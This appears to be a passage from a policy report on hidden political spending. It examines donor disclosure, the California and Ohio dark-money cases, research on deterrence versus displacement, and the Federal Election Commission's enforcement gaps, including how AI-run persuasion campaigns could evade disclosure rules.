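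Committees can also conceal which suppliers they pay. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises a May 2026 complaint in which the group accused two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding whom they paid. Think Big had reported sending 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had sent 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two companies registered on the same day and that both give mail centres as their official locations. The Campaign Legal Center argues that established firms must have done the work, and that the law required the super PACs to name them.

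The complaint's allegation is unproven, and the FEC lacked a quorum to rule on it when it arrived. If it is right, the donors would still be visible but the operators would not. If Dunn's nonprofit gave its money to a super PAC that hired the consultant through a new LLC, the filings would show neither Dunn nor the consultant, and a reporter could not use them to learn which software company had created Pete.

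### California, 2012: an audit before election day

On 15 October 2012, three weeks before an election, an Arizona nonprofit called Americans for Responsible Leadership gave $11 million to a California committee. The committee opposed Proposition 30, Governor Jerry Brown's tax increase, and supported Proposition 32, which would have limited political spending by unions. Hardly anyone in California had heard of the nonprofit. The watchdog group Common Cause complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator.

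The commission's power to audit a contributor's records was decisive. When Americans for Responsible Leadership refused to hand over its records, the commission sued, and on 31 October a judge in Sacramento ordered the group to comply. An appeals court put the order on hold, so the commission went to the California Supreme Court, which on Sunday 4 November unanimously ordered the nonprofit to produce its records that afternoon.

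The next day, one day before the vote, the nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Leadership, admitted that it was only an intermediary. The money had started at Americans for Job Security, a trade association in Virginia, and passed through the Center to Protect Patient Rights, another Arizona nonprofit. Voters learned the names of three organisations they knew nothing about, but not the name of any person who had paid. Proposition 30 passed and Proposition 32 failed. It is hard to say whether the disclosure affected either result, because the dispute had been in the news for weeks and the unions were also spending heavily.

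Investigators from the commission and the state attorney general's office spent most of the next year finding out why the money had taken this route. A California consultant, Tony Russo, had raised it from wealthy donors for Americans for Job Security, which planned to run issue ads. But issue ads that mentioned the ballot measures late in the campaign would have exposed the donors, so Americans for Job Security sent almost $25 million to the Center to Protect Patient Rights. The center's head, Sean Noble, worked with the political network around the billionaires Charles and David Koch, and Russo hoped the network would then send money to California from its own sources.

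If the arrangement was a swap, the dollars that arrived in California may not have been the ones Russo's donors gave, which would explain the puzzle over who counted as the source. Each donor could say he had paid for issue ads, and the nonprofits could say no one had told them to pass on anyone's money. Such a swap weakens any rule that depends on following particular dollars.

In October 2013 the two Arizona groups agreed to pay $1 million in fines, a state record at the time for a campaign disclosure case. The state also demanded that two California committees hand over the money they had received, $11 million from one and $4.08 million from the other. The second committee's money had come through an Iowa nonprofit. The settlement described the failure to report as inadvertent or, at worst, negligent, and nobody went to prison. Records from the case later revealed the names of individual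 donors to Americans for Job Security, including the investor Charles Schwab and members of the family that founded Gap. Political scientists have since used the list to study how such donors behave.

The audit exposed the organisations within three weeks of the donation. Identifying the individuals took another year and required documents and interviews that the commission could not have got through in the days before an election.

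### Ohio, 2017–2020: recordings and bank records

FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, wanted help for two money-losing nuclear plants in Ohio. Larry Householder, a Republican state representative, wanted to become speaker of the Ohio House. His political strategist, Jeff Longstreth, ran a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Generation Now, and FirstEnergy began sending it $250,000 a quarter in March 2017. By 2020 the company and its affiliates had sent Generation Now about $60 million, some of it through Partners for Progress, another nonprofit that FirstEnergy had funded.

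Generation Now spent the money on Householder's allies in the 2018 elections, often through other groups, so voters saw mailers and television ads from organisations that did not mention an electricity company. The new House elected him speaker in January 2019. That July it passed House Bill 6, which made electricity customers pay for a rescue worth about $1.3 billion, most of it for the nuclear plants. When opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum on the law, Generation Now paid for a campaign to stop them, including ads from a group called Ohioans for Energy Security, which warned that the Chinese government was behind the referendum effort. The ads hid FirstEnergy's role through a group name that gave no hint of the company and a nonprofit that could pay for them without listing its donors, neither of which required AI.

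The scheme began to be exposed when Matt Borges, a lobbyist on FirstEnergy's side and a former chairman of the Ohio Republican Party, offered money to Tyler Fehrman, a consultant on the referendum campaign, for information about the signature drive. Fehrman went to the FBI and recorded their conversations, and Borges gave him a cheque for $15,000. In a separate inquiry, undercover agents posing as developers who wanted a sports-betting law recorded Neil Clark, a lobbyist close to Householder, describing Generation Now as Householder's own nonprofit.

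The recordings gave investigators a reason to look at the accounts. Bank records showed payments going from FirstEnergy to Generation Now, and from there to political groups, Longstreth's company and Householder's personal expenses, including credit card debts and repairs to a house in Florida. Text messages and phone records linked the payments to meetings between Householder and FirstEnergy executives. In July 2020, the FBI arrested Householder, Longstreth, Borges, Clark and another lobbyist, Juan Cespedes.

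Longstreth and Cespedes pleaded guilty that October and later testified for the prosecution. Generation Now pleaded guilty in February 2021. In a July 2021 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty and admitted using 501(c)(4) groups to conceal payments meant to benefit public officials in return for official action. Clark died before the trial. In March 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Borges of racketeering conspiracy, and the judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in May 2025.

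At trial Householder argued that the money was ordinary political fundraising, and from outside much of the scheme looked that way. A company may give to a nonprofit, and a nonprofit may support candidates who agree with the company. Prosecutors had to prove an agreement to exchange the money for the law, and they did so with testimony from people who had been part of it. Because the charge was a bribery scheme, the jury did not have to decide whether Generation Now should have disclosed its donors. If FirstEnergy had given $60 million to a nonprofit whose leaders already supported nuclear power, with no promise from Householder, there might have been no crime to investigate, and the public might still not know who paid for the ads about China.

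## Does disclosure deter hidden influence or move it elsewhere?

In California and Ohio, investigators identified the individual donors and executives only after the campaigns were over. Disclosure rules are supposed to work sooner, by making someone like Dunn unwilling to pay for a campaign that would embarrass him if people knew. Suppose Congress made every nonprofit that handles election money publish its donors. The rule might deter Dunn from giving his $2 million, or he might send the money through a route the rule doesn't cover. He might also give as before, because he doesn't mind being named or doubts that anyone will look.

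It is hard to tell deterrence from displacement in public filings, because Dunn's name is missing either way. The most informative evidence therefore comes from studies that also tracked other routes of influence, and from a few cases in which a court or regulator opened a secret list.

### Small donors

Wood and Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) studied donors to state election campaigns between 2000 and 2008. According to the Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?*, it used 175,000 contributions to compare 14 states that strengthened their disclosure rules with five that did not. Donors in the 14 states became two to five percentage points less likely to give again, relative to those in the other five. That came to less than one lost donor per candidate, and small donors and people with unusual politics were no more likely than others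 to stop giving.

This is good evidence that disclosure deters few ordinary donors. But it covers people who gave directly to candidates, so it can't show how a donor who had always used a nonprofit would react to losing that option.

La Raja (2013), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, reached a gloomier conclusion from a survey of 1,000 American adults. He asked how much, from nothing to $2,500, they would consider giving to a local candidate who shared their views. Some saw only the question, while others also read that donors' names are posted on the internet for every donation, for those over $50, or for those over $100.

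The warnings did not change the share of people willing to give. But when the threshold was $50, the average offer fell from $101 to $48, and more people chose $25 or $50 instead of $100. They avoided disclosure in the easiest way, by offering an amount the rule didn't cover. But telling people that every donation would be public had no clear effect on the average amount. La Raja suggests that naming a specific figure may have been a stronger cue, so some people may have offered $50 because the question mentioned it.

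People who said their views were very different from those of their family, colleagues and neighbours reacted much more strongly. Among politically active voters in this position, the share willing to give fell by 51 percentage points when every donation would be public. But this group had only 56 people, split across four versions of the question, and the donations were hypothetical. La Raja also found that real donations of $100 or less to state house candidates averaged 35 cents per eligible voter in states with low disclosure thresholds and 45 cents in states with thresholds of about $100, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

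The best evidence on this question comes from people spending their own money. In May 2012, Perez-Truglia and Cruces wrote to 91,998 people who had recently given to a presidential campaign (*Partisan Interactions*, 2017). One type of letter explained how to look up donors on the FEC's website and listed the recipient alongside the five nearest donors. Some of these letters said that other households in the area had received one too, while the rest said that the recipient's was the only one. People who knew that their neighbours had the same instructions had more reason to expect someone to look them up.

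The researchers then followed everyone's donations for six months. In areas where 75% of donors' neighbours supported one party, the letter that mentioned other households cut donations from the local minority by 41% and raised donations from the majority by 15%. These estimates account for people who threw the letter away.

No law changed during this experiment. In a later survey, 86% of donors already knew that contributions were public, but 40% thought most of their neighbours believed they were confidential. The letters made it seem more likely that someone would check the records. The result also suggests why Wood and Spencer found a small average effect, since making donations more visible discourages some donors and encourages others. They looked for larger effects among ideological outliers, but donors with ordinary opinions can still be outnumbered by their neighbours.

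Donors can have good reasons to worry about disclosure. After Californians voted in 2008 for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, a website called Eightmaps put the names and approximate locations of the measure's donors on a map. La Raja cites reports of death threats against donors, vandalism of their property and boycotts of their businesses. The state had published the names, but other people had to work out what they showed. Youn (2015) describes how two activists and an investigative journalist made public the extent of giving by members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

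### Donors who can afford another route

The wealthy Californians in the 2012 case had far more money and a consultant to find a way around the law. They gave $28.9 million to Americans for Job Security on a promise of anonymity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Documents set off speculation about identity of secret donors* (2013). Rather than give up, the fundraisers sent most of it out of the state to avoid a rule on late campaign spending that, according to State of Elections (2014), a blog at William & Mary Law School, would have required disclosure of everyone who had given $100 or more.

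The political scientist Stan Oklobdzija later studied the donor list the investigation had made public. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Stan Nguyen Oklobdzija*, he found that the donors leaned strongly liberal, although the ballot measure campaigns leaned conservative. He infers that the donors stayed anonymous to avoid social pressure. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Campaign Money Has Changed Elections After Citizens United* (2018), he compared anonymous donations to a secret ballot, because they let people back causes they would be reluctant to support publicly.

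His explanation fits the 2012 letter experiment well, if rich liberals are seen as the outnumbered neighbour. But it relies on one list from one group, which can't show whether these donors would have given nothing if nobody had offered them a way to hide.

National figures are consistent with a lot of displacement. Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022), in *Disclosure in Democracy*, estimated that dark money in congressional races rose from $23 million in 2008 to $329 million in 2018, or from 7% to 47% of interest-group spending. The groups spending it concentrated their spending in the last months before elections and often passed money to one another. Their tax filings generally appeared several months after the vote. The Brennan Center, a law institute that favours stricter disclosure, counted at least $1.9 billion of dark money in federal races in 2024, nearly double the 2020 record.

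Some of this growth is new spending that used to be illegal, rather than money that would otherwise have gone through channels with named donors. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies and nonprofits to spend without limit on elections, as long as they did so independently of candidates. Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, compared states whose bans on such spending the ruling struck down with states that had never had one. In Denes and colleagues' summary of the result, independent spending rose more where there had been a ban. Denes and colleagues also count a super PAC's spending as dark money if they could link it to a nonprofit, which probably includes some money from donors the super PAC had named.

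The reasons for hiding can change too. Political Wire's *How Democrats Are Embracing Dark Money* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Democrats now lead in money from undisclosed donors, after a decade in which Republicans led. The Times attributes this partly to wealthy donors who fear retribution from President Trump. People usually defend anonymity as protection from reprisals for dissidents with little power, but here the same argument applies to donors who together spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A disclosure rule would identify these donors to both voters and the president.

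### India's secret donations

India provides the clearest comparison between open and hidden giving. From 2018, a company could buy vouchers called "electoral bonds" from the State Bank of India and pass them to a political party without the public knowing who had bought them. In February 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the scheme and ordered the release of the buyers' names, and by late March anyone could match each donor to a party.

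Puri and Vallée (2026), in *Corporate Dark Money in Politics*, compared these donations with the ones that parties had disclosed. Companies gave about $1.2 billion openly between 2003 and 2023, while the bonds brought in almost $2 billion in six years. The bonds' buyers, about 1,100 in all, tended to be larger and older companies than the open donors, and they gave more often, in larger amounts and to more parties. Companies that had given openly before the bonds existed changed in the same direction once they could give anonymously.

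The government had removed a cap on corporate donations at the same time, which could explain some of the larger amounts. But the change also applied to open donations, so it doesn't explain why so much money went into the bonds.

It is harder to say whether open disclosure had deterred these companies from donating or had pushed their money into other channels. India has a long history of illegal cash donations, and the government presented the bonds as a way to bring that "black money" into the banking system. If companies had previously donated in cash, some of the $2 billion replaced those donations rather than adding to them. Puri and Vallée leave this question open.

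When the names came out, the share prices of listed donors fell relative to what the researchers expected, and the losses were much larger than the donations. A company that had expected to be exposed would therefore have had a strong reason not to buy the bonds. Some secrecy may have been good for political competition, though, because companies were more likely to fund opposition parties when they could do so secretly.

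### Lobbyists who stopped registering

Lobbying raises a similar puzzle about people who disappear from a register. In 2007, Congress required registered lobbyists to report quarterly instead of twice a year and raised the penalties for violations. The number of registered lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 that year to below 12,000 by the middle of the next decade.

Some of them may have left the business, but the law also made it easy to stay without registering. If lobbying takes up less than 20% of the time a person works for a client, they don't have to register as that client's lobbyist. A former senator can therefore spend most of the week telling a company whom to approach and what to say, call it strategic advice, and stay off the register, a practice known as shadow lobbying. The political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated that spending on shadow lobbying in 2012 roughly equaled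 spending on reported lobbying, but he extrapolated from a sample, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The 2007 law may not be the only cause of the decline in registrations. In 2009 President Obama restricted the hiring of recent lobbyists into his administration, which gave lobbyists who wanted a government job another reason to leave the register. Both measures made registering less attractive but left the 20% rule unchanged, so it seems likelier that lobbying moved off the register than that it really fell by a fifth.

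### Buying a house through a company

Property records allow a cleaner test because they show a sale even when the buyer hides behind a company. Researchers should therefore be able to see whether a disclosure rule makes hidden buyers stop buying or switch methods.

Before 2016, someone could form a company, pay cash for a Manhattan flat and leave only the company's name on the deed. A bank has to check who is behind a company it lends to, but a cash buyer has no lender. In March 2016 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, began requiring title insurers to report who owned the companies that bought expensive homes this way. Title insurers protect buyers against faults in a property's legal ownership, and nearly everyone uses one. The orders at first applied to purchases above $1 million in Miami-Dade and $3 million in Manhattan. By late 2018, they covered 22 counties, with a threshold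 of $300,000. FinCEN made the names available to law enforcement but not to the public.

The economists Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found what looked like a large deterrent effect. In a 2018 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago site, they estimated that the weekly value of homes that companies bought in cash fell by 66% once the orders began. That amounted to $45 billion a year in the 17 states and Washington, DC, that they studied. They found no clear sign that buyers had switched to trusts, cheaper homes or neighbouring counties.

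But companies bought far less nationwide, even where no order applied, and Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that buyers feared the rules would spread.

*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) used a longer run of data from the same source, the property company Zillow. It covered 22 million purchases in 289 counties from 2015 to 2019 and compared counties under a FinCEN order with counties not yet covered. It found no lasting change in the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies.

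The two teams differ mainly in how they decided which buyers were companies. Hundtofte and Rantala used a buyer-type code in Zillow's data. Collin and colleagues searched buyers' names for the words that state registries use for companies and trusts, and they conclude that the earlier study probably misidentified many buyers. Their explanation also fits the geography better, because a problem with the codes could easily affect many states at once, while an order in Miami is less likely to scare company buyers away in other states.

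Collin and colleagues also checked whether buyers had tried to stay just under the reporting thresholds. They found no bunching of sale prices there, although prices in New York do bunch just below $1 million, where a 1% "mansion tax" begins. Buyers apparently did not adjust prices to keep their names from the Treasury, as they do to save $10,000 in tax.

The only hint of deterrence came after the first orders, in Miami and Manhattan, where purchases by newly formed companies fell by about 30% and purchases by companies from the most secretive states fell by about half. But purchases by people with mortgages fell there too, which suggests that the local markets had weakened for other reasons.

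FinCEN did collect useful names. By mid-2019, 37% of the purchases it learned about involved someone whom a bank had also reported for suspicious activity. Banks report many innocent customers, but the figure suggests that people with reason to avoid attention kept buying. Collin and colleagues blame weak enforcement, because nobody could point to a seized property or a criminal case resulting from the orders.

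They contrast this with research on offshore bank accounts, where sharing information between countries led to large falls in hidden wealth. Tax authorities can compare a list of foreign accounts with tax returns and bill the owners for unpaid tax. FinCEN's list gave buyers much less reason to expect a consequence.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. If Dunn formed a Delaware company to hide his donation, it would no longer have to report him as its owner. The original register wasn't open to the public, so it would not have helped Joan, but a prosecutor who found the company's name in a super PAC's report could have quickly looked up the owner.

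### Does a funder's name weaken the message?

Disclosure might also deter sponsors indirectly, by making their advertising less effective. If Joan ignores attacks on Baker once she knows that a dredging company paid for them, Dunn gets less for his money.

Political scientists have tested whether disclosure weakens attack ads. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an ad from an outside group and told some of them who funded it. Those who learned about the funders were more supportive of the candidate under attack. In a similar experiment published in 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack from an unknown group was more effective than one from the opposing candidate. Naming the group's donors removed that advantage, but the attack still worked about as well as the candidate's own.

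That benefit gives sponsors a reason to use bland group names even when they have nothing illegal to hide. Denes and colleagues compared voting precincts on either side of the boundaries between television markets, where similar voters see different ads. A 10% increase in dark money ads was associated with 1.8% more votes for the candidates the groups favoured. This is evidence that the ads worked, but we can't tell from it how much of their effect depended on hiding the donors.

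Politicians supported by dark money groups were also less likely to win re-election. Denes and colleagues interpret this as voters punishing politicians for serving their donors. Another explanation is that these groups choose close races, and politicians who win close races are more likely to lose the next election.

The experiments probably overstate the effect of ordinary disclosure, because the researchers showed everyone the donors' names. Joan would have to look up the donors to Citizens for Open Rivers herself. *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, from the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association critical of such rules, quotes legal scholars who think mandatory disclosure in general rarely works. Their criticism applies more to a filing on a government website than to a name shown on the screen.

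These experiments also used finished ads, whereas an AI talking with Joan can respond when she objects that a dredging company is paying for the conversation. It could concede the point and return to facts about jobs and flooding, and a fact-heavy style worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A funder's name may therefore weaken persuasion less in a conversation than in a 30-second ad, though this is a guess.

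### When disclosure deterred people

| Change | Who could learn the name | Easiest way to avoid it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters to presidential donors, 2012 | Neighbours | Give less or stop | Deterred the local minority and encouraged the majority |
| Stricter state donor rules, 2000–2008 | Anyone who searched | Stop giving to candidates | Little effect |
| California's rule on late campaign spending, 2012 | Voters and reporters | Send money through groups in other states | Displaced |
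| Lobbying reform, 2007 | Reporters and rivals | Spend less than 20% of the time for each client on lobbying | Mostly displaced, probably |
| Orders on home purchases, from 2016 | Law enforcement | Use a trust or buy a cheaper home | No lasting effect |

India isn't in the table because its government removed disclosure instead of adding it, but donors' response there is consistent with the other cases. Large companies had held back from giving openly, and they gave much more once they could hide their donations.

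People changed their behaviour most when they expected someone who mattered to them to see their name. Donors responded more to neighbours on their street than buyers of $3 million flats did to a federal bureau. Publication alone doesn't create that expectation. Denes and colleagues found less dark money where newspapers sold more copies, possibly because secretive donors avoid places where reporters would notice them. But less educated areas also attracted more dark money, so newspapers may not be the cause.

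Disclosure also deters donors only if the alternatives are worse than giving up. For someone donating $100, hiring a lawyer to set up a nonprofit makes no sense, so the realistic choices are to be named, give less or give nothing. For someone donating $2 million, the lawyer is a small extra cost. The penalty for being caught may also be small. The California committee that took the $11 million settled for $300,000, as KQED's *2012 Campaign Cash Scandal Ends With PAC's Shutdown* reported, and the two Arizona groups paid $1 million. Together, the payments equal about 12% of the $11 million, and some donors would gladly pay that much for a good chance of secrecy.

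These conditions make small donors easier to deter than large ones, which is the reverse of what most supporters of disclosure want. La Raja proposes raising the thresholds so that small donors can stay private while large ones cannot. That would work well for television advertising, where influence is expensive. AI weakens the link between the size of a donation and the size of a campaign. If the consultant needs only a software subscription to hold 20,000 conversations, the cost of Pete might also fall below a threshold high enough to keep Joan's $100 donation private.

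## What happens when disclosure rules are not enforced?

A rule that covered Dunn's gift would still need someone able to penalize him for ignoring it. The FEC alone is responsible for enforcing federal campaign finance law through civil penalties, but from 1 May 2025 until at least 7 December 2026 it had too few commissioners to open an investigation or issue a fine. Even when all six seats were filled, the commissioners had often split evenly and taken no action.

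### From complaint to penalty

Suppose a watchdog group suspects that Dunn told Citizens for Open Rivers to pass his $2 million to a super PAC, which would make the nonprofit a straw donor. The group, like anyone else, can send the FEC a sworn complaint. The agency's lawyers forward it to the people it names, read their replies and recommend what to do. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law.

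An investigation starts only after four commissioners vote to find "reason to believe". Until then, the lawyers have to rely on filings, news reports and whatever Dunn chooses to tell them. Once it starts, they can seek bank records and testimony, but four commissioners must also approve any subpoena. A finding of "probable cause" takes four votes too, and the FEC must then try to negotiate a settlement. If Dunn refuses to settle, the FEC can't fine him itself. Four commissioners must vote to sue, and a judge decides what he owes.

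The penalty for knowingly and wilfully giving in another person's name starts at three times the amount given and goes up to ten times for a large gift. Dunn would owe between $6 million and $20 million for such a violation, far more than the $1 million that the two Arizona groups paid in the California case.

No party may hold more than three seats on the FEC, so four votes require some agreement across party lines. Congress created the agency in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and the rule keeps one party from using it against the other. The rule also lets three commissioners stop any case at any stage.

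A case stays open after a 3–3 vote unless a majority votes to dismiss it. Moore (2025), a former FEC staff member, explains that the motion fails and the commissioners can then vote on a similar motion, do nothing or move to dismiss. For years, commissioners who had lost a 3–3 vote usually joined the others in closing the file, since there seemed to be nothing left to do.

### The companies that gave millions

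In 2011 W Spann LLC, a company only a few weeks old, gave $1 million to Restore Our Future, a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney for president. Its owner dissolved the company that summer. NBC News reported on the gift in August, and within days Edward Conard, who had worked with Romney at the investment firm Bain Capital, said the money was his.

Other companies soon made similar donations. In 2012 two firms that a Tennessee lawyer had recently set up gave more than $10 million to a super PAC run by the conservative group FreedomWorks. SPM Holdings, a company owned by the rapper Pras Michel, gave to a super PAC that supported President Obama. Watchdog groups complained to the FEC that the companies were straw donors.

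The commissioners voted on these cases in early 2016, more than four years after the first complaint, and split 3–3. The three Republicans agreed that a person could break the law by putting money into a company to hide a contribution. But they argued that companies had only been free to make such contributions since the *Citizens United* decision in 2010, and that the FEC had never explained how the straw-donor ban applied to companies. They thought it would be unfair to punish people without warning. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2020 as a reasonable use of the commissioners' discretion.

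The Republicans' argument was fair for 2011, but it is harder to make about a 2024 gift such as the $2.6 million from Ardleigh Impact. Their explanation also left a more difficult problem for later cases because it made the owner's purpose decisive. Evidence of purpose is usually in private messages and bank records, which the FEC's lawyers can't demand until the commissioners decide to investigate.

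In Michel's case, prosecutors later got those records. In April 2023 a jury convicted him of charges that included channelling money from Jho Low, a Malaysian financier, into the 2012 election. American law barred Low from contributing. An FEC investigation in 2016 might not have found this, but the bank transfers were already on record.

A second appeals court ruling, in 2021, made deadlocks harder to challenge. If the commissioners who block a case cite their discretion over which cases to pursue, even in a single sentence alongside other reasons, judges generally won't review the dismissal when a watchdog group sues.

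### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson's resignation took effect at the end of April 2025. Sean Cooksey had already resigned, and President Trump had removed Ellen Weintraub, who disputes his power to do so. Trey Trainor, the last remaining Republican, left that October to run for Congress.

The FEC had lost its quorum before, but never with commissioners from only one party remaining. Its rules for periods without a quorum let the remaining members approve some routine business, such as contracts and notices about people who have failed to file reports, but only with votes from more than one party. The two remaining Democrats therefore could not approve even those items, according to the FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025).

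The FEC lost its quorum five months before the federal government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. The lost quorum stopped only the work that needs commissioners' votes. The shutdown, which happened because Congress had not agreed on funding, stopped nearly all the agency's work, including reviewing reports, for about six weeks. The FEC still lacked a quorum when its staff came back. People sometimes confuse the two events. For example, Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote that the FEC had closed in October because it lacked a quorum.

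The FEC was unable to do most of the work that a sponsor like Dunn would fear. In April 2026 its chair, Shana Broussard, wrote in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that the commission had been unable to resolve enforcement cases or audits, make rules or issue advisory opinions, which are its formal answers to questions about the law. Staff could only continue investigations that the commissioners had already authorised. According to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), the FEC had imposed no fines in the 2026 fiscal year.

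Reports differ on how many cases were waiting. According to Public Citizen, Broussard said the number had risen from 154 to 307 in a year. But in NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026), Broussard counted 190 pending matters in December 2025 and 195 in March 2026. Complaints tend to increase in an election year, which could explain some of the difference, or the two counts may cover different things. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, put the backlog above 300 in early December, with about a third of the cases nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

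President Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on 1 December in a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on them and more than 100 other nominees on the evening of 7 December. Confirmation looked likely, but Issue One's announcement that day, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026), was premature because the campaign group wrote it before the vote.

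If the Senate confirmed both nominees, the FEC would have two Republicans and two Democrats. Because an investigation needs four votes, any one commissioner could block it, and a single resignation could end the quorum again.

### Can the FEC catch up later?

Brad Smith, a former Republican chair of the FEC, told NOTUS that "no decent attorney" would advise a client to break the law because the commission has no quorum. Garrett notes that the FEC can resume enforcement once it has enough members. Campaigns and super PACs kept filing reports and the FEC kept publishing them, so in 2026 anyone could trace most of Leading the Future's election money to its donors without an enforcement vote.

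Earlier losses of its quorum left the Federal Election Commission (FEC) with a long backlog that takes time to clear. The commission could not act for 266 days in 2019 and 2020, and for another 159 days later in 2020. In May 2020 it had more than 300 cases awaiting decisions, with nearly 100 approaching the five-year limit, according to Inside Political Law's *The FEC Appears to Be Exercising Its Powers Without a Quorum* (2020). By the time a lasting quorum returned that December, more than 450 cases were waiting. Broussard, who joined the commission then, recalled in Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair* that she worked late nights going through every case to decide which to take first.

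The restored commission imposed about $3.6 million in civil penalties in the 2022 fiscal year, though the total then fell every year. But Connecticut Public (2020) carried a prediction that all but the most trivial cases would probably end in partisan deadlock, and at least one of the biggest did. Campaign Legal Center had accused President Trump's 2020 campaign of disguising nearly $170 million in spending by paying it through other firms. In 2022 the commissioners split evenly on whether to investigate and closed the case. In 2026 the group made a similar allegation on a smaller scale, that Think Big and American Mission hid their suppliers, so that complaint may well end the same way.

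The present gap has already lasted longer than the two earlier ones combined, and the agency has fewer people to deal with the backlog. It lost 52 employees between October 2024 and December 2025, including 13 from the general counsel's office, which handles complaints. The number of transactions committees reported rose from 45 million in the 2012 fiscal year to 503 million in 2024. NOTUS thought it plausible that the FEC would not rule on some current complaints until 2029 or later. The five-year limit on Ardleigh Impact's gifts, made in February and March 2024, runs out in early 2029.

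In December, Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that said dozens of stalled complaints would probably end in dismissal. A careful lawyer would still tell Dunn to obey the law, as Smith says, but if Dunn asked how likely he was to pay a penalty, the lawyer would have to say it is less likely than in 2024.

### Who else can investigate?

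State and city regulators kept working. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2026) listed 45 matters that its staff had opened on their own initiative, from leads such as news stories and audits. Regulators like these can demand records, as California's did in 2012. But that case concerned state ballot measures, and federal law overrides state rules on contributions to candidates for Congress. If Dunn's money went towards defeating a congresswoman, a state regulator would have little power to ask where it came from.

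Watchdog groups can sue suspected violators themselves, but only after filing a complaint with the FEC. If the commission doesn't act within 120 days, the group can sue the FEC over the delay. If a judge finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still doesn't act within 30 days, the group can sue the suspected violator. In 2020, The Fulcrum, a news site about democracy, reported that a judge had given the FEC until the following January to act on a complaint against the group Iowa Values, after which Campaign Legal Center could sue Iowa Values.

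A private group that gets permission to sue can use the court to demand bank records and question witnesses under oath. But getting permission may take years, and the defendant can contest every step. The FEC also does not publish pending complaints, so voters may not know there is anything to sue about.

A restored quorum can also close this route, since the lawsuit loses its grounds if the FEC acts on the complaint. Some commissioners who favoured enforcement kept the route open by refusing to vote to close deadlocked cases, so the cases remained formally unresolved. Critics have called this a "weaponization" of the process. CREW (2026) defended the tactic in a court brief, arguing that the real abuse is when commissioners withhold their reasons for a vote and so prevent a judge from reviewing it.

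Criminal prosecutors have the strongest powers. They don't need the FEC's permission, and they can search homes and offer suspects deals in exchange for testimony. They can prosecute people who use straw-donor companies. In 2018 Global Energy Producers, a new company owned by Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, gave $325,000 to a super PAC supporting President Trump. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that July. The FBI arrested both men in October 2019, and prosecutors showed that the money had come from a private loan, not from any business. Fruman pleaded guilty in 2021, and a jury convicted Parnas soon afterwards.

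Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone knowingly broke the law, so they tend to leave borderline cases alone. They also work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and the president is the subject of complaints pending at the FEC. The department has already narrowed its criminal enforcement of foreign-agent rules.

Journalists can reveal a sponsor faster than regulators do. Conard came forward voluntarily within days of NBC's report on W Spann, while the FEC took more than four years to decide not to investigate. But nobody has come forward for Tamarack Aspen, the nonprofit behind the Kentucky ads, and journalists can't compel disclosure or subpoena its bank.

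### What this means for an AI rule

CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the FEC in July 2026 to act on artificial intelligence. The commission could not write a rule at the time. In September 2024, when it had all six members, it rejected a petition for a rule on AI-generated campaign material, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applied regardless of the technology used.

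Some parts of a disclosure law work without a vote by the FEC. If super PACs had been required to list their AI suppliers in their regular reports, those that complied would have disclosed this information throughout the past 19 months. But a rule that relied on the FEC to decide whether a particular software company was hiding someone else's involvement would have revealed nothing, because the agency could not have opened an investigation.

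Delay would also do more damage in an AI case. The bank records in Michel's case were still available a decade later, but an AI company may delete a customer's prompts within weeks. The FEC notifies only the people named in a complaint, and the watchdog group that complains about Dunn's nonprofit may not know which company's AI wrote Pete's posts, so that company may not be notified. The consultant's instructions could be deleted before four commissioners agree to issue a subpoena.

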